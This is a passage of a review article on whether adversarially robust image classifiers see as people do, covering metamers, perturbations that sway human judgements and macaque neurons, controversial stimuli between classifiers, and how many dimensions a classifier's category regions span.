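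Feather and colleagues added a smoothness term and a penalty on extreme pixel values to the search for an ordinary AlexNet's metamers. People named these smoother metamers more often than the original ones, but less often than the metamers of an adversarially trained AlexNet made without such terms. The smoother pictures also tended to match the network's activations less well. At the first layer, only 2 of 400 pictures made with the strongest setting met the matching criteria. A smoothness term can therefore make a picture easier to recognise partly by loosening the match to the network's activations.

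The search without an extra term shows what a network's metamers are typically like. Testing whether people recognise *every* image that a robust model treats as equivalent is harder, and requires searching for images they don't recognise. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to do this without a perceptual metric. It turns an image of a goose into one of a terrier without changing the network's answer, as follows.

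1. Compute the direction from the current picture to the photograph of the terrier.
2. Remove the part of that direction that lies along the input gradient, since only that part changes the confidence in "goose" to a first approximation.
3. Take a step in the remaining direction, and add a small correction that raises the confidence again.
4. Repeat, and stop if the confidence falls too far below that of the original photograph.

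The result looks like a terrier, but the network still labels it "goose" with high confidence. The method worked for arbitrary pairs of categories, including on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The robust network's images were further from the target photograph than the ordinary network's (average LPIPS distance of 0.057, compared with 0.002) and sometimes contained faint traces of the original animal. A robust vision transformer left clearer traces, with a distance of 0.219.

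Robust training made one aspect worse, because it broadened the region that the network assigns to a goose, which now includes more pictures of other things. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended each original photograph with pairs of these disguised pictures and measured the network's average confidence in the original label across all the blends. It was 0.83 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the ordinary one, although the ordinary network was more confident about the original photographs. This agrees with the earlier finding by Tramèr and colleagues on digits, and extends it to photographs for changes much larger than the training budget.

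These pictures are not metamers in the strict sense, because preserving a single confidence value is a far weaker constraint than matching a whole layer. They do show, however, that a robust classifier can confidently give the same label to images that people would label differently.

### Stretching the image as far as it will go

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for images that differ as much as possible from a reference photograph at one layer of a network, while the network's score for the category stays as close as possible to its original value. A gradient-free evolutionary search chose among candidates from an image generator. Changes in pixel space mostly affected brightness and contrast, those at a middle layer affected texture and colour, and those at a deep layer affected viewpoint or the number of objects.

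In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, images from an ℓ2-robust ResNet-50 were easier to name than those from the ordinary network, whichever layer the search had stretched. But the advantage shrank as the stretched layer got deeper, because the robust network's images became harder to name and the ordinary network's became easier. The images that most strongly activate the robust network's category units were about as easy to name as real photographs, so a researcher who looked only at those images would wrongly conclude that robust training had solved the problem.

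The trend differs from the one for metamers, and Tausani and colleagues attribute the difference to the search method. Metamers stay near the target's activations, whereas the new method searches towards the limit of what the network tolerates. The generator also keeps the images fairly natural, so leftover noise can't explain why people failed to name them. The result may be specific to ℓ2 training. With an ℓ∞-robust ResNet-50, the images stayed recognisable or became more so with depth, but only other networks judged those images, not people.

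### Letting people guide the search

Unlike the methods above, which generate images from a model before testing them on people, *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) used people's answers to guide image generation. It shifted the texture statistics of a photograph, as computed at an early, middle or late layer of a robust ResNet-50. Eight participants saw the original and altered images away from the centre of their gaze, then saw one of them again and said which it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake, so it settled on a change that people could barely notice.

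People needed the largest changes when the shift was defined at the early layer, and several measures of image difference gave the same ordering. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its late processing. This seems to contradict the finding that metamers fail at late stages.

However, the two experiments test for opposite errors. Every shift in this search changes the network's activations, so a high threshold means that the network is too sensitive, responding to changes that people miss. An unrecognisable metamer is evidence that the network is too invariant. A network can easily be too sensitive in its first layers and too invariant in its last. The tasks also differ, because people tell textures apart at the edge of vision in one and name objects in the other. Early-stage metamers are easy to name largely because they barely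 differ from the photograph.

### One network's quirks or a gap common to all?

If networks shared invariances that people lack, they should recognise each other's metamers even when people can't. Feather and colleagues tested this by presenting each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 or from self-supervised networks, but they recognised those from adversarially trained networks much more often. Across 219 stages of the visual models, the other networks' average accuracy on each stage's metamers closely tracked people's accuracy.

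The noise in an ordinary network's metamers is therefore mostly a quirk of that network. Feather and colleagues suggest that training picks one of many functions that fit natural images equally well but differ on unnatural ones. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks rather than add new invariances peculiar to each network, since it produces metamers that other networks recognise more often.

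*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) supports this reading with a different kind of evidence. Across 162 models, the more a model's internal dimensions recurred in other models, the more accurately it predicted human judgements (correlation 0.76).

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried one remedy. They searched for images that match the activations of three or four networks at once, switching between networks every ten steps. Late-stage images from groups of convolutional networks, ordinary or robust, remained recognisable to networks outside the group. Accuracy on late-stage images averaged 41.9%, compared with below 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Groups of ordinary transformers did not produce recognisable images. Groups of robust transformers produced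 natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them.

An average of 41.9% is still low, but some of the shortfall probably comes from the search rather than from a gap that all the networks share. Even early-stage images, which are normally easy, reached only 47.7%. Lukas and colleagues tested recognition only with other networks, not with people. Images that many networks classify correctly but people cannot name would be direct evidence of a shared gap, and finding them would require showing ensemble metamers to people.

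Individual people might also have invariances that others don't share. No one can test this by generating metamers for a person's brain, because the method needs access to the activations. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances aren't inevitable in a recognition system, since adversarial training and reduced aliasing removed many of them from networks. The argument is reasonable, although no network they tested lost them all.

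The unrecognisable content of metamers is thus mostly specific to individual networks, although every kind of network tested so far, including robust ones, tends to produce it. All networks may also share a smaller difference from human perception, but in the metamers of ordinary networks, each network's own noise would hide it.

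## Do changes that sway a robust model also sway people and brains?

Metamers test what a robust network does not respond to. The complementary test starts from changes that the network does respond to and checks whether people and visual neurons respond to them too. Adversarial examples show that ordinary networks fail this test, but swaying a robust network takes larger changes. Researchers have shown images altered to sway robust networks to people, and to monkeys with electrodes in their visual cortex.

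### Steering people's answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, designed the image changes using four ResNet-50 networks, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The "wormholes" are short paths through image space from one perceived category to a very different one. Starting from a photograph, the researchers ran projected gradient descent on one of the networks to make it give either any wrong category (a disruption) or a category they had chosen (a targeted change). The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then clicked one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

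Changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at a budget of 30. With the network trained at a budget of 3, disruptions at a budget of 30 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Targeted changes at that budget made people choose the prescribed category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Targeted changes also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, with a 55% success rate. Disruptions were about as strong at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain them.

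People were still less sensitive than the networks. Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second network that had the same design and training as the one used to generate the changes, but different random starting weights. Testing the original network would have been unfair, because the changes were computed from its gradients and nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system. People needed about twice as large a change as the second network to be equally disrupted.

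Stronger robust training did not always bring the networks closer to people. Image changes made with the network trained at a budget of 1 transferred less well to people than those made with the network trained at 3, and the network trained at 10 needed larger changes for the same effect. Srinivas and colleagues found a similar peak at intermediate strength when they measured gradients. The norm also mattered, since changes made with networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which most robustness rankings use, steered people significantly less well.

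### How small is a change of size 30?

Gaziv and colleagues argue that the result challenges the assumption that human perception is stable under small changes. But a change of size 30 is ten times the budget used in training. Spread evenly over the picture, it moves each colour value by about 20 levels out of 255, which can be plainly visible. Someone who sees a dog's face redrawn with a cat's features and answers "cat" has not made a mistake. On this reading, the experiment measures how efficiently a robust network can redraw a picture.

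The researchers called 30 small because they estimated that random changes up to this size leave people's category judgements intact, and found that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They also tried moving each photograph towards a real picture of the target category, within the same limit, and people's answers did not shift. Size alone therefore can't explain the effect. However, ℓ2 length is a poor guide to what people notice, as the goldfinch and the pineapple showed, so a change can be small by this measure and still add a recognisable object.

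The objection refutes the claim that people are vulnerable to changes they would not notice. It does not refute the narrower but still useful finding that robust networks, unlike ordinary ones, can be used to find directions in which human judgements change quickly.

The experiment also samples only changes that sway the network, so it cannot detect changes that sway people but not the network, such as the terrier that a robust network still labelled "goose".

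### Attack images that people misread too

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that changes to CIFAR-10 images within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 often alter the true label, although the budget is meant to be small enough to prevent this. They trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts and qualities of artificial images, and fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from these quantities. The predicted accuracy levelled off near 90%, even for unlimited data of perfect quality. The best network they trained reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

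To find out why accuracy falls short of 100%, the team examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that this network misclassified under attack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had changed the image to show a recognisable object of the wrong category, and most of the human labellers chose the same wrong category as the network. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

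Benchmarks grade every attacked image against its original label, so they penalise a network for agreeing with people when an attack has changed what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right. Removing the invalid images raises the estimate for people to 96.46% and the network's score to 79.49%.

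The human figure of 90.46% is strikingly close to the predicted plateau, but both numbers are rough. The plateau is an extrapolation, and the human figure comes from three raters who knew the project. The human figure may also be too high as a ceiling for a network that sees as people do, because the attack searched for images that fool this particular network. An attack on human perception itself would presumably find more images that people misread. The same reasoning suggests that invalid images should become more common as networks improve, because fooling a human-like network requires changing what people see.

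However, invalid images account for only 28% of this network's failures. People could still read the other 1,902 images, so most of the failures are the network's own errors. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that scaling current methods to human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists can run a similar test on single recording sites in the brain. They usually record from V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, or from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area that supports object recognition. To build an encoding model, they show an animal many natural images, record how strongly each site fires, and fit a weighted sum of a network's activations to predict the firing. They can then use the fitted model to design new images that should raise or lower a site's activity.

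In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from three macaques and used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2. Overnight between two recording sessions, they searched for changes to new photographs that would shift the activity of a small group of IT sites, typically ten, in a chosen direction while otherwise disturbing it as little as possible. In one experiment, the target site fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for unaltered photographs and at an average of 514 for the altered ones. Across the experiments with arbitrary combinations of sites, the intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended one. The changes looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, but they did not measure what observers could see.

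The model's ranking of which directions were easiest to reach largely held in the animals, but the recorded effects were weaker and less clean than it predicted. Some of that gap may come from fitting the model rather than from a difference between network and brain. When the researchers replaced the monkey with simulated sites taken from the network itself, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was still five times lower than predicted. Their main results include no comparison with an ordinary network, so they show that a robust network can be used to steer neurons, but not that robustness made this possible.

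In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face-selective regions of IT. They built encoding models from an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 and fitted them to the responses to 800 natural images. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to further natural images almost equally well. For each of the five most reliable sites, the researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps meant to raise the site's firing gradually from low to high.

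The robust model's images produced the intended gradation, with an average correlation of 0.855 between intended and recorded firing, compared with 0.470 for the ordinary model's images. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust model mostly altered the contours of faces, while the ordinary one altered textures such as hair and fur. The team also synthesised images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

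Five sites per animal is a small sample, but a larger experiment gave the same result. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) reports recordings from V3, V4 and IT in five macaques, with encoding models built on ten networks. Most of the models predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and the vision transformer consistently controlled the neurons, so the advantage is unlikely to be specific to one network design. Prince, Wang and colleagues published a fuller account in August 2026, and Reznik and colleagues cite it as evidence that robust models give stronger control.

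### Why good predictors can be poor controllers

Two models can predict a neuron's responses equally well but differ greatly in how well they can be used to drive it. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, trace this difference to the way natural images vary. Photographs vary a lot in their broad patterns but little in their very fine detail. The regression that fits the encoding model therefore has little information about how much weight to give the fine detail, and noise in the recordings can make that weight large.

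An invented example with two features shows the effect. Suppose a coarse feature has variance 1 across natural images, a fine feature has variance 0.0001, and the neuron responds only to the coarse feature, with weight 1. One model learns the correct weights, (1, 0), and the other learns (1, 5). To drive the neuron, we move the image's features one unit in the direction of each model's weights.

| Fitted weights (coarse, fine) | Variation explained on natural images | Predicted rise in firing | Actual rise |
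|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (1, 5) | 99.75% | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The faulty weight barely affects prediction because the fine feature hardly varies in photographs. But the weight largely determines how the second model changes an image, and the neuron ignores most of that change. If the second model is given the image designed by the first, it correctly predicts a rise of 1.0 because the fine feature has not moved. This matches the findings that Wang and colleagues set out to explain. Models that failed to control neurons tended to add fine, high-frequency patterns, and some of them could still predict which images from other models would work.

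The theory applies to encoding models in general, so its link to robustness is an inference, though a natural one. Adversarial training reduces a network's response to faint patterns, so the regression has fewer of them to amplify by mistake. The off-manifold account explains recognisable gradients in classifiers in the same way.

The effect seems to extend to hearing. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) synthesised sounds for which an ordinary and a robust network predicted different activity across the human auditory cortex. They played the sounds to people during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through blood flow. The robust network predicted the responses substantially better in every region tested. With natural sounds,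 the difference between the networks disappeared.

For human vision, the comparable evidence is still mostly computational. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted encoding models to fMRI responses in regions that prefer faces, bodies or scenes, and looked for the small image change that most altered each model's prediction. Ordinary models predicted the responses well, but changes too small for people to see, at an ℓ2 budget of 5, shifted their predictions drastically. The changes that moved one ordinary model had little effect on the others, so at most one of these models could be most sensitive to the same changes as the brain.

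Changes made using robust models transferred better, especially to other robust models. When the researchers let the budget grow until every model's prediction moved by the same amount, the changes from robust models altered recognisable things, such as making a picture more or less face-like to change the predicted response of the brain's face region. The study did not scan people viewing the altered pictures, so the predicted brain responses remain untested.

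### Where robust training brings no gain

Most of the evidence for robust networks so far comes from images designed with a model. Results on ordinary photographs are mixed. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI* found that adversarial training made encoding models more stable but less accurate at predicting brain responses. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) instead used fMRI responses to predict CLIP's representation of the picture a person was viewing. Robust versions of CLIP matched the brain responses better and made it easier to retrieve the right picture.

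In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) asked the narrower question of whether, when a brain and a network separate two categories, the same images are easy or doubtful for both. They measured this with decision variable correlation.

1. Take two categories, such as cars and planes, and the responses of one observer (a monkey's neurons or a network's last layer before the scores) to pictures of both.
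2. Find the direction in those responses that best separates the two categories.
3. Place every picture along that direction. A car near the middle is one that the observer could almost take for a plane.
4. Repeat for a second observer, and correlate the two sets of positions within each category.
5. Correct for noise in the recordings, and average over all pairs of categories.

Two observers can be equally accurate and still correlate poorly if different cars look plane-like to them. Qian and colleagues used existing V4 and IT recordings from two macaques, with 100 neurons each, that viewed 3,200 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. The animals only looked at the pictures, so the "decisions" come from the analysis, not their behaviour.

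| Observers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 ordinary ImageNet networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 robust networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with each other | 0.69 |

The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is small compared with the spread among networks, so it is safest to conclude that robust training brought no gain. More surprisingly, the last row shows that after adversarial training, networks of different designs agreed with each other more than the two monkeys did. This suggests that such training leads networks to a common solution that differs from the monkeys'. The metamer experiments left open whether all networks share a difference from human vision that each one's own noise conceals. These figures are what one would expect if they do, but two monkeys and 200 neurons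 are a small sample, and the pictures may not matter to monkeys as they do to people.

The conflict with the steering experiments is smaller than it looks, because the two methods differ in more than their images. Prince and colleagues alter a photograph step by step and follow one site's response, which tests whether the network and the neuron are sensitive to the same small changes around that photograph. Qian and colleagues compare hundreds of unrelated pictures, in which two cars differ by far more than any change used in adversarial training. They ask whether agreement on small changes to an image extends to the representation as a whole.

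Encoding models are also more flexible than decision variable correlation, because the regression can give each of the network's features whatever weight suits a particular neuron. Qian and colleagues do not fit the network's features to the neurons, and instead use the network's own way of separating cars from planes. A robust network may therefore contain features that resemble those of IT neurons but combine them differently to tell categories apart.

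Steering can succeed even if the model and the neuron agree only partly. If a neuron responds to the outline of a face, and a model responds to the outline and background together, an image that strengthens both outline and background will still drive the neuron. Reznik and colleagues make the same point about changes that alter people's answers.

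## Do robust models draw category boundaries where people do?

The steering experiments don't show where a robust network draws the line between two categories. Test photographs rarely do either, because accurate classifiers agree on nearly all of them, sometimes for different reasons. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. Such a network could classify test photographs accurately while ignoring the animal.

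Their remedy is the controversial stimulus, an image optimised so that two models confidently give it different labels. For classifiers A and B and the digits 3 and 7, the simplest score to maximise is

controversiality = the smaller of [ A's probability for "3", B's probability for "7" ]

The search starts from noise and follows the gradient of this score, and people then label the result. Ordinary adversarial examples assume that a small change left the true label unchanged, but this method doesn't need that assumption. When two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong, and Kriegeskorte points out in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) that both can be.

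Golan and colleagues applied the method to nine digit classifiers and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Participants rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present and could rate them all as absent. Most pictures made using pairs of ordinary networks meant nothing to people. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary networks did. A network that also learned how images are distributed did better still over the whole set. No classifier predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants did.

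When both classifiers in a pair were robust, the pictures were often unrecognisable. The classifiers' failure to reject these pictures is little evidence about their category boundaries, because a classifier trained only to tell ten categories apart has not learned to reject images that belong to none of them. To compare boundaries, researchers need pictures that people can classify.

### Four robust classifiers and sixty people

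Reznik and colleagues produced such pictures in 2026 with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet.

1. Choose two of four robust ImageNet classifiers and assign them different categories from a list of eight, for example "lion" to one and "golden retriever" to the other.
2. Give the generator 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two categories.
3. Score the picture by −log P₁(lion) − log P₂(golden retriever), which is close to zero only if each classifier is confident in its own category.
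4. Let an evolutionary search, which uses the scores but no gradients, adjust the generator's inputs for up to 500 rounds.
5. Repeat from at least eight random starting points and keep the three most controversial pictures.

The stimuli were 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered category pairs. Each of the 60 online participants judged 168 pictures without a time limit, so every picture received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target categories and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or a guess.

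| Classifier | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with people on pictures that targeted it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

The majority answer of the other nine people who saw a picture predicted a participant's own answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

### Why the scores average 50%

The gap between 50% and 85% is less damning than it looks, because the design forces the four scores to average 50%. Participants chose between two options, each the answer of exactly one of the two classifiers being compared, so every response counted for one classifier and against the other. Each classifier also appeared in the same number of pictures, 504, so all four scores have equal weight in the average.

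An average of 50% does not measure how much robust classifiers differ from people. The search looks for cases where classifiers and people differ, so four classifiers that differed from people only in rare cases would get the same average.

The design fixed the mean score at 50%, but individual classifiers could score above or below it. To show what a human-like classifier would have scored, Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with as much random variation as real people showed. That classifier agreed with the simulated participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of the judgements of pictures made to target it. The other three classifiers would then have to average about 38% to keep the overall mean at 50%.

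Nothing like this happened with real participants. The most uneven split within a pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, and no split differed significantly from an even one after correction for multiple comparisons. Ambiguous pictures don't explain these near-even splits. When all ten participants gave the same answer, one of the two classifiers had to be wrong, and each of the four agreed with people on 45.3% to 54.5% of these pictures. None of the four has boundaries close to the average person's, and the data give no good reason to prefer any of them.

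Reznik and colleagues also used a score that accounts for confidence, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101, scored 0.15 and 0.10, slightly but significantly above zero. The two transformers did not differ significantly from zero.

### Classifiers that the search did not target

On pictures a classifier had no part in making, its rate of agreement with people can fall anywhere from 0% to 100%. On pictures made with the other three, the four classifiers matched participants' choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 additional robust classifiers from the RobustBench ranking on all 1,008 pictures and found agreement of 60.7% to 73.2%. These scores are well above chance, so robust classifiers share part of the human boundary, but they are well below the 85.9% achieved by the majority choice of the other participants.

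People differ from one another too. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses *controversial stimuli* to study these differences. It describes nearly 20,000 artificial digits that 246 people judged, and their answers varied a lot. A classifier might therefore depart from the majority and still resemble some individual. Reznik and colleagues checked this by comparing single participants. Two participants agreed on 81.3% of judgements on average, while a classifier and a participant agreed on 67.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Two of the classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time.

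The comparison is still somewhat biased against the classifiers. The search was for pictures that divide robust networks, not people, and other robust networks with similar training probably find the same pictures difficult. Reznik and colleagues accept that individual observers may have weak points too, which experimenters can't easily target. The 14-point gap therefore applies to these pictures and may be larger than the gap on pictures chosen neutrally.

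The study also included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether robust training moved the boundaries closer to people's. Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that robust training helps.

Robust accuracy did not predict agreement with people. Across the 17 classifiers, Reznik and colleagues correlated two measures of agreement with each classifier's size, its accuracy on unaltered photographs and its accuracy under attack. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With 17 classifiers, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. But a relationship strong enough for a robustness ranking to replace a test with people is unlikely.

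### How many images does a classifier accept?

Controversial stimuli are single images on which a classifier and people disagree. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) try to measure the whole region of image space that a classifier assigns to a category. They define the classifier's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images to which it gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. They sample this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until that probability passes 0.9, repeating the process up to a million times.

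They then ask along how many directions the samples vary. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal directions of the samples, which are the perpendicular directions that statisticians use to summarise how data spread. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

If three directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the third variance shrinks to 0.01, the ratio falls to 2.02, so directions with little variance add little to it.

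For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural photographs in one category. For an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which matches images to captions, had a region of more than 135,000 dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" and one of about the same size for a string of random letters. Samples from these regions look like static.

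### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exist because a model's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, so every dog photograph lies close to it. They make this argument precise for a simplified region, a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions placed at random among images with D colour values, each between 0 and 1.

Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a squared amount that averages 1/6, so two random images are at an average squared distance of D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10. An ellipsoid with d dimensions removes the difference along those d directions, provided that it reaches far enough. The D − d other directions still contribute 1/6 each. With R for the typical radius of the ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image is approximately

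(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The second term covers cases where the ellipsoid is too short to reach the image even along its own directions. Salvatore and colleagues drew the radii evenly between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3.

| Dimension d of the region | First term | Second term | Average distance (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510.3 | 0 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470.3 | 0 | 21.7 |
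| 3,060 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11.2 | 3.3 |

The paper reports a squared distance of about 50 at full dimension, although its formula and radii give about 11. Either way, the distance falls steeply as the region fills the space. But even the smaller figure means a distance of about 3.3, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 per colour value can move an image an ℓ2 distance of at most about 1.7. The simplified model therefore explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

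### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested the prediction on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy. More robust networks had regions of lower dimension, and those regions lay further from random starting images. They plot both trends but don't report a correlation coefficient. They found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on ImageNet.

The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. Their principal directions matched those of photographs barely better than chance, and they did not reproduce the balance of coarse and fine detail found in photographs. Nearly all their samples still looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the categories with the lowest dimension. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

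A correlation across existing networks doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability, and the table gives a reason to doubt that it does. Reducing d from 250 to 10 lengthens the distance by only 4%. If the simplified model were right, the most robust networks would already have most of the benefit of reducing d, yet attacks on them still succeed on more than a quarter of test images.

The 0.9 threshold may also produce part of the trend. Robust networks assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign more than 95%. The threshold therefore includes most photographs for an ordinary network but excludes many for a robust one. The robust network's region may look smaller partly because the network is less confident overall.

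An earlier measurement found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) cut random flat slices through image space and looked for the slice with the fewest dimensions in which they could find an image of a given category. If a slice with few dimensions is enough, the category's region must have many. CIFAR-10 regions again had over 3,000 dimensions, but the number was higher for wider networks, networks trained on more images and networks that coped better with noise and blur. It was lower for networks trained on shuffled labels, which learn nothing useful. Both trends may be real, because the robust networks in this study resisted random damage rather than deliberate attacks, and the two methods measure dimension differently. But a low dimension alone is not a sign of human-like categories.

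### Are photographs a fair yardstick?

The comparison between 3,060 and 10 also treats classifiers and people differently. A classifier's region includes every array of pixels it accepts, even images no camera will ever record, while the region used for people includes only photographs from a dataset. But people also recognise cats in drawings, in cartoons and on a badly tuned television. Tramèr and colleagues account for this in their definitions, in which people agree on labels for many images that would never occur in the data. The generated pictures in the 2026 experiment are such images, and participants labelled them fairly consistently.

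We can test how much this matters with noisy photographs. Suppose photographs of cats have a participation ratio of 10, and we add independent noise to each of the 3,072 colour values until the noise contributes as much total variance as the photographs do. The sum of the variances doubles, so its square, the numerator of the ratio, becomes four times as large. The denominator hardly changes, because the noise is spread thinly over thousands of directions. The ratio rises to about 40, still far below 3,060 and well below 250.

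The gap for ordinary networks therefore doesn't come from leaving out noisy photographs. The rest of the human category is harder to estimate. A fair measurement would sample it in the same way, by starting from noise and changing the picture until a person says "cat", but no one has done this. The static that ordinary networks accept as a cat is good evidence of a mismatch by itself, because anyone can see that it isn't a cat. For the most robust networks, the claim that the mismatch is still exponential depends on the number 10, which describes a collection of photographs rather than a human concept.

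### Where local robustness stops

Adversarial training fixes the correct answer only inside a small ball of radius ε around each training image. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four standard datasets, images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, except for a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. Balls around images with different labels therefore don't overlap, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust, but there are gaps between them. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, where ε is 0.031, the closest two training images of different digits are 0.094 apart once three bad examples are removed. Even between these two images, about a third of the line lies outside both balls.

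When two images are further apart, nearly all of the path between them lies outside the balls around them. On CIFAR-10, a ball with a budget of 8/255 covers at most one part in 10³⁶⁹⁴ of all possible images, and the balls around all 50,000 training images together cover at most one part in 10³⁶⁸⁹. Most of the remaining space is static that no one would label, but it also contains the drawings, blends and generated pictures that people can classify.

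The network still has to classify images outside the balls, and it does so by extending whatever worked inside them. The result can match human judgement, as when large changes along a robust network's gradient produce a recognisable animal, but a network can also be perfectly robust and get these images wrong. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST handwritten digit is a fairly good sign of an "8". Most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't alter the count. This feature is predictive and very robust, but drawing a "1" more thickly doesn't make it an "8". The dataset contains only tidy, centred digits, so neither the labels nor the attacks penalise the network for using the feature.

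Golan and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption behind local robustness, that the region a classifier assigns to a category is compact and its boundaries lie far from the training examples. Adversarial training pushes the boundaries out of the small balls around those examples but does not ensure that the region is compact. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) measured how confident CIFAR-10 classifiers were about unrelated images. A classifier with no preference among the ten categories would be 10% confident. The ordinary network averaged 62.0% confidence and an adversarially trained one 55.8%.

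They then added a second term to adversarial training:

robust loss on CIFAR-10 images + λ × the average over unrelated images of [ the maximum over small changes of the loss for *not* giving all ten categories equal probability ]

Average confidence on unrelated images fell to 33.9%. Robust accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5 barely changed, from 70.4% to 70.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.8% to 93.5%. Two networks can therefore be equally robust near the training images but behave very differently away from them, depending on what else their training covers.

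The extra term teaches a network to be unsure about images that belong to no category, but not how to classify images that do belong to one. For example, most people may call a generated animal a lion while a robust classifier labels it a golden retriever. To draw the boundary between two categories where people do, training would need some information about how people classify the images in between.

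## Do other routes to human-like vision also give robustness?

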